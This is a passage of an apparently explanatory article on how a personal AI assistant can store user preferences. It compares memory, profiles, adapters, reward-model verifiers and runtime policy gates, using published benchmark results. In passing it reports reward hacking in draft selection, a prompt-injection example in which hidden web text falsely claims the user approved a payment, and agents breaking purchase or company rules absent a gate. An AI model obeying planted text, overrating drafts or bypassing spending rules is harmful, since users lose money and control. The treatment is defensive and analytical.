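An adapter adds no text for the model to process, but it makes serving many users at once harder. A server usually processes many users' requests together because they all pass through the same matrices. With private adapters, it can still compute Wv for everybody at once, but it must compute a different BAv for each person. If 1,000 users write at the same time, their adapters take up 8.4 GB of memory in addition to the base model's 14 GB, and the server must fetch others from storage as new users arrive. A phone avoids this problem because it normally serves one person.

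Replacing the base model is harder to avoid. Marta's matrices A and B correct the errors one particular model makes when it imitates her, and they won't even fit a model whose matrices have a different shape. After an upgrade, a developer with a million private adapters has to train a million new ones, which is possible only if the developer kept the users' emails. A hypernetwork reduces this to one large training run and a quick conversion for each user, but it also needs the users' examples again. Text in a profile or an external memory works with the new model immediately.

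## What direct comparisons of memory, profiles and adapters found

Private adapters are only worthwhile if they clearly beat text in a memory or a profile, because a developer has to train, store and eventually replace each one. Several research groups have compared these stores on the same users and tasks, with conflicting results. In one study, retrieval from memory improved results about 14 times as much as adapters did, while in another, adapters beat retrieved records with all six models.

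### What the LaMP benchmark measures

Many of these comparisons use LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a 2024 benchmark with seven tasks. Each question comes with one user's history. Depending on the task, the system has to tag a film, predict a product review's star rating, reword a tweet, choose which of two papers a researcher will cite, or write a headline, a paper title or an email subject. Some studies also use a version in which the system sorts news articles into categories.

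The score measures agreement with a reference answer, usually what the person wrote or chose. It is accuracy for the choices, average error for the star ratings, and ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, for the writing. Real behaviour is a better standard than a language model's rating of an answer, but word overlap is a crude way to compare texts. If Marta gave an email the subject "Boiler trouble" and the system proposed "No heating since Monday", ROUGE-1 would be zero, though she might have been happy with either.

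LaMP also lacks most of the items on Marta's list. It contains no stated rules, such as an allergy or a spending limit, and it doesn't measure whether users are satisfied. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) criticises it for testing mainly surface imitation, such as writing style, rather than a person's beliefs. A high LaMP score is therefore evidence that a system can imitate someone's past behaviour on a narrow task.

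### Training on one user's data and nothing else

Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested all seven tasks under a strict privacy rule that one user's data could not influence another user's answers. They compared adding four retrieved records to the prompt, training a LoRA on the user's history, and doing both. The base model was FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022 that read at most 512 tokens in these tests. They tried only one model because the experiments involved training 37,560 adapters and used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

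On average, retrieval improved the scores by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. The table shows the best result among four adapter sizes.

| Task (measure) | No user data | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Tagging movies (accuracy) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error in stars, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
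| Writing headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Writing titles for papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Writing email subjects (ROUGE-1) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Rewording tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

The effect of retrieval varied widely around its average. It raised accuracy on citations by a third but barely changed the paper titles. The average gain also depended on a good search method. The retrieval column comes from a system that picks the most suitable of several search methods for each request. Plain keyword search, averaged in the same way, gives a gain of only about 8%.

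Salemi and Zamani attribute the adapters' weak results mainly to a lack of data. On five of the seven tasks, users with longer histories were more likely to benefit from an adapter. Retrieval showed the opposite pattern, presumably because the right records are harder to find in a long history. This analysis counted only whether each user's result improved or worsened, not by how much.

Paper titles didn't fit the pattern, probably because the adapter had learned from other people's prose. In 17 of the 18 cases where the adapter made a title worse, the user was not the primary author of most papers in their history. Training on any documents with several authors could cause the same problem. Marta's adapter would have it if a colleague had drafted many of her emails.

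Salemi and Zamani's other explanation, offered as a hypothesis, is that FlanT5 had probably seen most of the public test data during pre-training, so training on it again taught the model little. The adapter's largest gain was on email subjects, which come from a private collection. But this supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the adapter improved performance by 2.4% on email subjects and 2.3% on product ratings, which come from public reviews. Retrieval improved performance on email subjects by 29%.

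A mismatch between training and testing probably contributed too. For citations, the adapter learned to write an abstract from a title but was tested on choosing between two papers, where it did no better than chance. Retrieval put the titles of the user's own papers directly into the question. The mismatch can't explain the poor results on movies and headlines, where the training examples had the same form as the test.

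### What other users' data adds

Adapters did better when developers first trained the model on the task with other people's data. Cao and colleagues did this with data from 274 to 19,899 other users, depending on the task, then personalised Llama-3.1-8B for up to about 100 of the most active users. The table compares retrieval of one, two or four records (whichever worked best), a written profile, OPPU's private adapters and the team's own trained prefix, TAP-PER.

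| Task (measure) | Task training only | Retrieval | Profile | OPPU | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 64.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 73.2% |
| Categorising news (accuracy) | 78.9% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Tagging movies (accuracy) | 59.5% | 59.8% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 75.1% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error in stars, lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.375 | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.170 |
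| Writing headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.219 |
| Writing titles for papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.491 | 0.502 | 0.538 |

Even here, an ordinary private adapter clearly beat retrieval on only two tasks, movies and ratings. On the other four, it tied or did slightly worse. The tests for citations, ratings and paper titles have only 107 to 123 questions each, so a difference of one or two points on them means little.

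TAP-PER came first on every task, but it combines trained parameters with the user's past records, so it isn't a pure alternative to memory. Its lead also depends on the base model. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, retrieving two records produced better paper titles than TAP-PER did.

Much of TAP-PER's performance carries over to users it was never trained on, because its shared parts learn from other people how to use a user's history. Cao and colleagues trained those parts on half of the users and tested them on the other half, without any personal parameters. ROUGE-1 for paper titles was 0.575, compared with 0.522 for retrieval, and accuracy for movies was 62.7%, compared with 61.2% for retrieval plus a profile.

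The same explanation fits the job-matching task in *VIBE-BENCH*, where Jiang and colleagues found a large advantage for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models reached an F1 score of 83.15 (F1 balances false alarms against missed matches), compared with 66.50 for models prompted with a profile and 62.73 for models prompted with the full history. The fine-tuned models had at most 14 billion parameters, and some of the prompted ones were far larger. But none of the test users appeared in the training data. Each fine-tuned model used the same trained parameters for every user and read the user's conversations as text, so the information about the user stayed outside the parameters.

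Fine-tuning taught the models how jobs relate to hobbies, but not which way of coping suits which personality. On the coping task, the fine-tuned models' wording was closest to the reference answers, but they chose correctly only 18.0% of the time, less often than prompted models with no user data. When Jiang and colleagues added a sentence to the history that stated the preference, fine-tuned models scored 100% on both tasks.

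Adapters don't always need other users' data. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on each LaMP user's own history and raised accuracy on movies from 33.6% to 53.3%. Salemi and Zamani also used only each user's own data, but gained just a tenth of a point. Longer histories probably don't explain the difference, since Salemi and Zamani's users had 87 tagged films on average, while Cao and colleagues' adapters helped users who averaged 56. Many of Salemi and Zamani's users had far fewer than 87, but the base model and training method probably matter as well. For citations, accuracy suffered without shared training. The best system that Zhang and colleagues trained without other users' data reached 54.5%, while OPPU, with about 100 times as much training data, reached 79.7% on the older Llama-2-7B.

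### Opinions and facts

Zhang and colleagues also built a test that depends less on imitation. In the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and give a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Given about 48 candidate replies to a post, the model has to find the one that earned a delta. The test has 133 posts by 41 people, and the model can learn from about 183 past discussions for each person. The table shows the average of four ranking scores.

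| What the model used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No user data | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| The three most recent discussions | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| The three most relevant discussions | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| A written profile | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| An adapter trained on the task | 31.2 | 30.2 |

Adapters worked better than a user's recent records with all six models tested, which ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters. This is plausible because three old discussions show little about what persuades someone, and people can rarely describe it themselves. An adapter can learn from many replies that the person accepted or ignored.

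However, the results depended heavily on the training method. When Zhang and colleagues trained adapters with DPO, a method that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, the scores were 26.3 and 28.0, about the same as with no user data. A related method cut Qwen's score to 17.4. Seeing no gain from one training method is therefore weak evidence about adapters in general.

Another test checked whether the full system had learned anything personal by replacing a user's profile and adapter with somebody else's. The score fell, and it fell most when the other user had a similar posting history. Two such users may still find different replies convincing, so the system confidently applied the wrong preferences.

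For facts, adapters have no such advantage. In *On the Way to LLM Personalization*, Magister, Metcalf and colleagues (2025) turned 100 past conversations into questions and answers and trained a LoRA on them. Their system, PLUM, answered 81.5% of questions about the conversations correctly, so an adapter can store facts. But they acknowledge in the 2024 preprint that PLUM did not outperform retrieval. They used only Llama 3 8B Instruct and did not examine how well PLUM remembers several conversations on the same topic or on conflicting ones. Marta's meeting times are such a case. An editable memory that recalls facts at least as well is the better place for them.

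### When retrieved text makes answers worse

An adapter can also score higher because the method it is compared with is weak. Kim and Kim compared the stores on long texts by 100 users per task, with Gemma-3-4B as the base model. They ran each ordinary method both on the latest period's data and on all the data so far. The table gives the better ROUGE-1 result, averaged over four periods.

| Method | Writing abstracts | Writing reviews |
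|---|---|---|
| No user data | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Retrieval | 0.301 | 0.276 |
| Profile | 0.305 | 0.286 |
| OPPU | 0.319 | 0.309 |
| SPRInG (adapter and filtered records) | 0.350 | 0.326 |

For reviews, both kinds of text did more harm than good. People review unrelated products, and an old review of headphones doesn't help with a review of a tent. SPRInG's filter reflects this difference, letting old texts influence 92.3% of the abstracts but only 41.4% of the reviews. With that filter and an adapter, records that would have been distracting became useful.

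Adapters also needed careful training. When OPPU trained its adapters on all the accumulated data, its score on abstracts fell from 0.319 in the first period to 0.282 in the fourth. Retrieval from the same data started below OPPU but ended above it, at 0.296.

Adding records to an adapter's prompt does not reliably improve results. Cao and colleagues found that one retrieved record raised OPPU's accuracy on news from 79.4% to 80.9% but cut its accuracy on movies from 67.9% to 54.2%. In the Change My View test, adding recent records to the adapter improved the average score with four models and lowered it with two. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the records and the adapter sometimes conflict. A developer combining the two should test the adapter with and without records on each task.

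### Larger models and longer contexts

It is uncertain whether these gains would hold on current models. The largest model given an adapter in these experiments had 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models, but their data show no clear trend with size. The adapter's lead over recent records was 6.6 points with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.8 points with Phi-4, which is about the same size.

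Longer context windows make storing preferences as text more competitive with adapters. An adapter that beats a prompt containing four records may not beat one containing the whole history when the model is capable. In *HorizonBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 did about ten points better with the full history than with ten retrieved messages. Jiang and colleagues tested full histories, but they used short ones and compared them with shared fine-tuning. None of the experiments above compares a private adapter with a long, complete history on a large current model.

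There is also little evidence on Marta's email style, the preference that seems best suited to an adapter. Cao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left out LaMP's email task because they had no access to the private data. The only remaining result, with FlanT5, covers just subject lines and favours retrieval. It would be sensible to start by putting ten of her emails in a current model's prompt, and to train an adapter only if the drafts still don't sound like her.

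| Condition | Store that the evidence favours | Evidence and its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system has few records about the user | External memory | Salemi and Zamani; one old base model |
| The answer depends on a fact from an earlier conversation | External memory | Magister and colleagues; 100 conversations, one model |
| The user has made the same kind of judgement many times | Personal adapter | Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues; models of up to 14 billion parameters |
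| The history is long and much of it is irrelevant to the request | Personal adapter, with records only when they closely match | Kim and Kim; one small model in the main comparison |
| Indirect clues matter, and the developer can't train anything | User profile | Jiang and colleagues; synthetic users and small margins |
| Indirect clues matter, and many other users provide examples | Shared weights, with the user's history as text | Jiang and colleagues; worked on one of two tasks |
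| The user's private writing shows a style | External memory in the only direct test | Salemi and Zamani; subject lines only |
| A large current model can read the whole history | Undecided; text is cheaper to try first | No direct comparison in these experiments |

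## Using a verifier to select answers the user would prefer

Putting ten of Marta's emails in the prompt may make only some drafts sound like her. A verifier can pick out the better ones. The system stores the preference in the verifier and leaves the generator, the model that writes the drafts, unchanged. This suits preferences that are easier to recognise than to describe. Marta, for instance, could probably tell which of two drafts sounds more like her. Unlike an adapter, a verifier that reads only text also keeps working when the developer replaces the base model.

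### Programs, rubrics and reward models

A short program is enough to check Marta's citation format. It can find the references in a draft and check that each has its author, year and punctuation in the right place. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it checks only the form, so an invented reference in the right format would pass.

Preferences about style or content usually need a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model applies. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, PARL, that writes a rubric from a user's past texts. A draft's score is the share of criteria it meets. A rubric for Marta's emails might require each email to put the request first, use no exclamation marks, stay under 100 words and end with "Cheers". A draft that meets three of these four criteria scores 0.75.

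PARL has a model propose criteria, tests each one on the user's past texts and keeps it only if enough of them meet it. The strictest setting requires all the texts to meet it, which can discard real habits. If Marta writes "Cheers" in 95% of her emails, ten randomly chosen emails will all contain it only 60% of the time. All her emails meet a criterion such as "is polite", but almost any draft does too, so it barely helps to choose between drafts. PARL therefore also trains the model that proposes the criteria, rewarding criteria on which the user's own text scores higher than imitations by other personalised systems. For finer scoring, the judge in *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) grades each criterion from 0 to 2, and *P-GenRM* (2026) gives each criterion a percentage weight.

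A personal reward model learns from the user's choices instead of written criteria. Each training example contains a request x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The standard objective turns the difference between their scores into a probability:

```
P(user prefers y⁺ to y⁻)  =  σ( r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻) )
loss                      =  − Σ log σ( r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻) )
```

Here r_u is the score the model gives an answer for this user, σ is again the logistic function, and the sum runs over the user's comparisons. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives the user's choice a probability of 73%, and the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the comparison adds 1.31. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

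When a verifier is trained on comparisons, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that such shifts make scores for different requests incomparable. This is harmless when the system chooses among drafts for one request. But if a developer wants the system to return nothing when even the best draft is poor, the system needs a minimum score, and training on comparisons does not provide one that represents the same quality for an email and a recipe.

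### Learning from a few examples

Most users will make few comparisons. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) trained a separate LoRA reward model for each of a sample of users from PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between model answers. Each user had about 20 comparisons, with about 16 available for training. On the rest, the reward models predicted the user's choice 54.8% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, 58.9% with Gemma-2-9B and 49.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to overfitting, and instead trains a starting point on many users that adapts more easily to a new user.

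A verifier can also work without being trained for each user. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one judge for everybody. It reads a sample of the user's writing and two candidate texts, reasons about their style and gives each candidate a score. They trained it on about 17,200 pairs based on the writing of 63 authors. The better text in a pair was either another text by the same author or a version of the author's text with a few synonyms swapped in. The worse text came from another author or from a language model, which either imitated the style or wrote something barely relevant. The judge first learned to reproduce the reasoning of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever it scored the better text higher.

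The table shows how often each judge gave the better text the higher score, for authors absent from the training data.

| Judge | Writing samples | News articles | Emails and essays | Blogs, interviews and chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 1 | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as above | 1 | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as above | 3 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 92.6% |
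| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% |

One sample worked nearly as well as three, which is encouraging for new users. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the trained small one, so a developer with access to a strong current model might not need to train one. However, the tests cover only three news authors and three authors of other texts, and barely relevant texts are easy to reject. The tests also measure whether a text resembles the user's writing, which is not always what the user wants. Marta wants emails that sound like her, but someone who knows his own emails are too blunt may want more tactful ones.

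### How many drafts to generate

Suppose that a share p of the generator's drafts would satisfy the user. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of N drafts is good is

```
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

If each draft independently has a 20% chance of being good, eight drafts will include a good one 83% of the time, but this falls to 8% if each draft has only a 1% chance. A verifier cannot select an answer that the generator never wrote, so preferences that drafts rarely satisfy have to go into the prompt or the parameters first.

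Verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose one accepts 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. If 20 of 100 drafts are good, it accepts 18 of those and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so only 69% of the accepted drafts are good. If the system keeps generating until the verifier accepts a draft, the user still gets a bad answer 31% of the time, however many drafts the system is allowed to generate. If only 1% of drafts are good, only 8% of accepted drafts are good.

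Reducing false acceptances helps most. If the verifier accepted 1% of bad drafts instead of 10%, the share of accepted drafts that are good would rise from 69% to 96%. If it accepted every good draft but still accepted 10% of bad ones, that share would rise only to 71%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit in programming tasks, where incomplete tests accepted some faulty code. Weaker models produced more of these false positives, so even with extra attempts they could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

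This arithmetic assumes that every draft is either good or bad, that all drafts have the same chance of being good, and that the drafts are independent of one another, as are the verifier's mistakes. But drafts from one model tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, the model writes only good drafts for one request in five and only bad ones for the other four. On average, 20% of drafts are still good, but choosing among eight is no better than writing one.

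### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness

The error rates above are invented. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing reward models recognise personal preferences. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the list and one that deliberately doesn't, and the reward model has to prefer the first.

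Most of the models saw no information about the user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the subject. With the user's actual list, it reached 98% to 99%, although it had an advantage because it was judging answers it had written to fit that list. Adding the user's raw history made general reward models less accurate. When another model first turned the history into a list of criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. Checking an answer against written criteria therefore seems much easier than working out what the criteria should be.

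Some of the success without user information may come from differences in the answers' general quality. Ma and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but their human raters scored the chosen answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55.

A further experiment tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. Six reward models each selected the best of 16 drafts from the generator, a very small model called Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a larger model scored the selected drafts against the users' lists. A separate test used each reward model to train the generator. The table gives averages over the three subjects. Without selection or training, the generator scored 0.136.

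| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score with best of 16 | Score after training the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model was also the most useful, but the least accurate came second in both tests. The rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Ma and colleagues call accuracy a faithful predictor of usefulness because earlier benchmarks did worse, with correlations of at most 0.14. But with only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. A developer should test a verifier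 by having it choose among drafts from the generator it will work with.

### When more drafts make the answer worse

All six reward models improved the answers when used to select among 16 drafts, but two of them made the generator worse when used to train it. Training optimises for the reward model's score much harder than selection does, and this training omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so it could push the generator towards answers that the reward model overrated.

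Selection has the same weakness in a milder form. Suppose that Marta's verifier has learned that she likes short emails, and gives its highest score to a reply so short that it leaves out the information requested. Say 20% of drafts are good, 1% are these empty replies and 79% are bad drafts that the verifier correctly ranks below the good ones. The system returns a good draft only if the pool contains at least one good draft and no empty reply, which has a probability of 0.99^N − 0.79^N:

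| Drafts generated | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning a good draft | 20% | 57% | 77% | 83% | 53% |

If the verifier overrates one draft in a hundred, a larger pool is more likely to contain such a draft, and the system will then always pick it. This is usually called reward hacking, and it can lower the quality of the chosen answers as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that quality can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors are distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it, and proposes pessimistic scoring, which leaves the reward model unchanged. The simplest precaution is to measure quality at several pool sizes, using a judge other than the verifier.

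### Selecting among 64 drafts

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested selection from large pools of drafts on nine datasets. Three came from LaMP (headlines, paper titles and tweets), three contained questions that need long answers, and three asked for explanations of why a product or place suits a user. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 64 drafts for each request, using a prompt that included some of the user's history or a summary of it. The measure was ROUGE-L, which rewards a draft for sharing words with a reference text in the same order.

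When the researchers picked the draft with the highest ROUGE-L, which requires knowing the reference, the score was still rising at 64 drafts. The pools therefore contained better drafts than a typical one, but four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rarely selected them. The best of the four captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and none of it for the long answers. As the pool grew from one draft to 64, the score of the drafts InternLM2 selected fell by 0.038 on paper titles and 0.025 on tweets. On explanations, however, two of the general models gained up to 0.025.

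The researchers' own ranker has only 2.8 million parameters. It takes the generator's internal values for the request, the user's history and the draft, and predicts the draft's ROUGE-L. It did better with 64 drafts than with one on every dataset, and with 64 its lead over the best general reward model ranged from 0.010 on tweets to 0.048 on explanations of Amazon products. It also chose the best drafts on all nine datasets when they were scored by BLEU, another measure of word overlap, though it had not been trained to predict BLEU.

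The ranker's advantage seems to come from having learned what texts for these tasks usually look like, rather than from knowledge of individual users. On the explanations, giving it another user's information changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008, and the same was true of several personal reward models trained on each user's comparisons. The generator had already read the user's information, so the drafts were personal before selection. General reward models can also learn what these texts usually look like. After fine-tuning on drafts from the same tasks, one with 8 billion parameters beat the largest version of the ranker on every dataset by 0.004 to 0.026.

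The reference texts for the long answers came from *Personalized RewardBench*, where Gemini 3 Flash, not the users, wrote the answers. The study is therefore good evidence for training a verifier on the task, but it gives little support for storing one person's preferences in the verifier when the prompt already contains the same information.

### Scoring before the draft is complete

Generating and scoring several candidate answers adds time. Generating 64 short drafts took 0.65 seconds on one graphics processor, and 64 long answers took about 11 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took another 2.4 seconds on average to score a pool. The small ranker would take a tenth of a millisecond if it could reuse values computed during generation, but the version tested had to recompute them, which took about 0.13 seconds.

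Some systems avoid the pool by scoring each possible next token while the model writes. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) takes the score from a personal adapter:

```
score(token)  =  log P_adapter(token | text so far)  −  log P_base(token | text so far)
```

If Marta's adapter raises the probability of "Cheers" from 5% to 60%, the word's score is log(60/5), or about 2.5, while lowering "Regards" from 40% to 20% gives it a score of −0.7. The system picks the highest-scoring token from a list of candidates. Choosing tokens this way exaggerates whatever the adapter learned, including its mistakes. *CARD* (2026) stores less for each user, a short vector that adjusts the scores of candidate tokens, but it relies on adapters shared by groups of users.

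Ma and colleagues also used their small ranker in this way, but let it influence a token only when the generator was uncertain. One guided draft was usually about as good as the best of two to four complete drafts. On tweets it beat the best of 64, but on headlines it was worse than a single ordinary draft. Judging unfinished text also has a limit, because nobody can tell from the first half of an email whether the second half will answer the question.

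### Keeping the criteria readable

A trained reward model can be as opaque as an adapter. If Marta keeps choosing short answers that happen to have no bullet points, the model may learn, without anyone noticing, to give lower scores to answers with bullet points. Asking a language model judge to explain its score helps only partly, because the explanation can be plausible without matching what determined the score.

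*EXACT* uses comparisons to choose readable words instead. It starts from a fixed list of 42 attributes, such as "Concise", "Formal" and "Empathetic". For each of the user's past comparisons, it adds one attribute at a time to the request until it has a set A of three, each time choosing the attribute that most increases

```
log P(y⁺ | x, A)  −  log P(y⁻ | x, A)
```

The probabilities come from the unchanged base model, so there is no reward model to train. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past request and adds its three attributes to the prompt. The method therefore turns the user's choices into something much like a memory record. It does not score tokens as the model writes, although Yu and colleagues call it decoding-time personalisation.

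Retrieving attributes for each request allows for preferences that depend on the topic. One user preferred numbered steps in an answer about cooking lasagne but flowing text in one about last-minute studying. On PRISM, the attributes correctly predicted users' choices 65.9% to 66.6% of the time, depending on the base model, clearly better than the separately trained reward models. On a second dataset of choices between summaries, they did better with two base models and half a point worse with Qwen2.5-7B. Each PRISM run tested ten users with about four comparisons each, so a difference of a few points means little. The reported results varied by only about a point or less between groups of users, which is surprisingly little for tests this small.

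The selected attributes can still be wrong. If the short answer Marta chose was also the more formal one, the system may record "Formal" instead of "Concise". But she could see that word in the record and replace it.

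## Enforcing preferences with runtime policies

A runtime policy suits preferences about actions that are hard to undo, because software checks each action before it happens. If the system records "Formal" instead of "Concise", Marta gets a few stiff answers until she corrects it. But she can't take back an email the assistant has sent, and she may not recover money it has spent.

If the sentence "Confirm any purchase over 100 euros" is only in the prompt, the model may still write a tool call for 130 euros without asking. Under a runtime policy, the call first goes to a program called a gate, which reads the tool's name and arguments and returns "permit", "ask" or "block". The model can't skip this step because it has no other way to reach the shop.

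### How much enforcement changes

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the difference with simulated customer-service agents. The agents had the company's policy in their prompt, and in one condition a gate also enforced rules derived from it. The table shows the share of state-changing calls, such as those altering a booking, that broke the policy.

| Company and model | Policy only in the prompt | With the gate |
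|---|---|---|
| Airline, gemma-4-26B | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Shop, gemma-4-26B | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline, Llama-3.3-70B | 86.9% | 7.1% |

Under a looser reading of the airline's confirmation rule, the gate's effect with gemma was smaller but still a 14-fold reduction. Task success stayed the same or rose. Both models are open and moderate in size, and a stronger model might break fewer rules when given only the prompt. The rules were company policies rather than one person's preferences, but a gate would enforce Marta's rules the same way.

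The gate relies only on tool results and the user's own messages, never on the model's claims. If a web page contains the hidden text "Marta has approved this payment", the model may treat it as true, but the gate still has no confirmation from her. In a banking test, attackers who planted instructions in the data the agent read succeeded in 46.5% of cases without the gate and in none with it.

The gate also stopped some legitimate work. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks this could be chance. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The gate blocked the payment because the rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before.

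### From a sentence to a log entry

Marta's sentence about purchases leaves several things open. Software needs to know which tools count as buying, whether the price includes delivery, and how long a confirmation lasts. A complete rule could look like this:

```
rule:            purchase-7
source:          Marta, 4 March: "Confirm any purchase over 100 euros with me."
applies to:      order_food, buy_item, book_ticket, renew_subscription
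condition:       total with delivery and tax, converted to euros, > 100
result:          ask Marta
price missing:   ask Marta
her yes covers:  one attempt, same shop, same items, same total
```

The line about a missing price closes a common gap. The rule "block if the price is over 100" lets a purchase through when the tool call contains no price. Requiring confirmation unless the price is known to be 100 or less stops that purchase until the user confirms it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the second form for confirmations. In their system, a confirmation also expires after one use, even if the action fails, because an agent that retries by itself may do something the user didn't approve.

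When the assistant orders Friday's dinner, the gate writes a log:

```
6 March, 18:04   order_food, three dinners, 130.00 euros
                 purchase-7: 130.00 > 100, held
6 March, 18:06   Marta pressed "confirm"
6 March, 18:06   order placed, confirmation used
```

Now suppose the assistant places two orders of 60 euros each. Both pass, because neither exceeds 100, although together they cost 120. The model need not be trying to evade the rule. It might simply order from two restaurants. A cumulative limit catches this by adding up recent spending that Marta has not confirmed:

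```
ask if   price of this purchase
         + unconfirmed purchases in the last 24 hours   >   100
```

| Time | Price | Single-purchase rule | Unconfirmed total, with this purchase | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 60 | Permit | 60 | Permit |
| 10:05 | 60 | Permit | 120 | Ask; Marta confirms |
| 15:00 | 30 | Permit | 90 | Permit |
| 18:00 | 20 | Permit | 110 | Ask |

Confirmed purchases don't count towards the total. Otherwise one confirmed dinner for 130 euros would make the assistant ask about every coffee for the next 24 hours. The total covers the previous 24 hours because a limit per calendar day would allow 100 euros just before midnight and 100 more just after. The gate must also add each amount to the total as soon as it permits the purchase. If it waits for the receipt, it may check two simultaneous orders against a total that includes neither.

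The cumulative limit is stricter than Marta's sentence, which was about single purchases. She may be happy with two unrelated orders of 60 euros, so the system should propose the limit and let her decide.

### Translating rules automatically

Few users would write a rule like purchase-7 themselves, so a language model usually has to translate their sentences into rules. In *NOMOS*, the model chooses from a fixed list of conditions, and software derives the rest of the rule. The system repeats the translation five times and keeps what most attempts agree on. Even so, 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop had structural defects. One required customers to authenticate before any action, which blocked the tools that perform authentication. Others would have required approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

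Software can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, but this comparison doesn't show whether a working rule means what the original sentence meant. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time agents should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful cases. A personal assistant could run a new rule on Marta's last month of orders and show her which ones it would have held.

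A rule can also look active but never apply. In a test with the messaging program Slack, one rule checked an argument called "recipient" that the tool didn't have, so it let everything through. Replacing it with a broader rule cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, which would make a personal assistant nearly useless.

Another risk arises if the model that acts for the user also writes the rules that limit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a manipulated prompt could then gain extra authority through the authorisation process. One remedy is to show the user a readable version of the proposed permission to approve, narrow or reject. This takes the user's time, but a lasting rule needs approval only once.

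### When the assistant should ask

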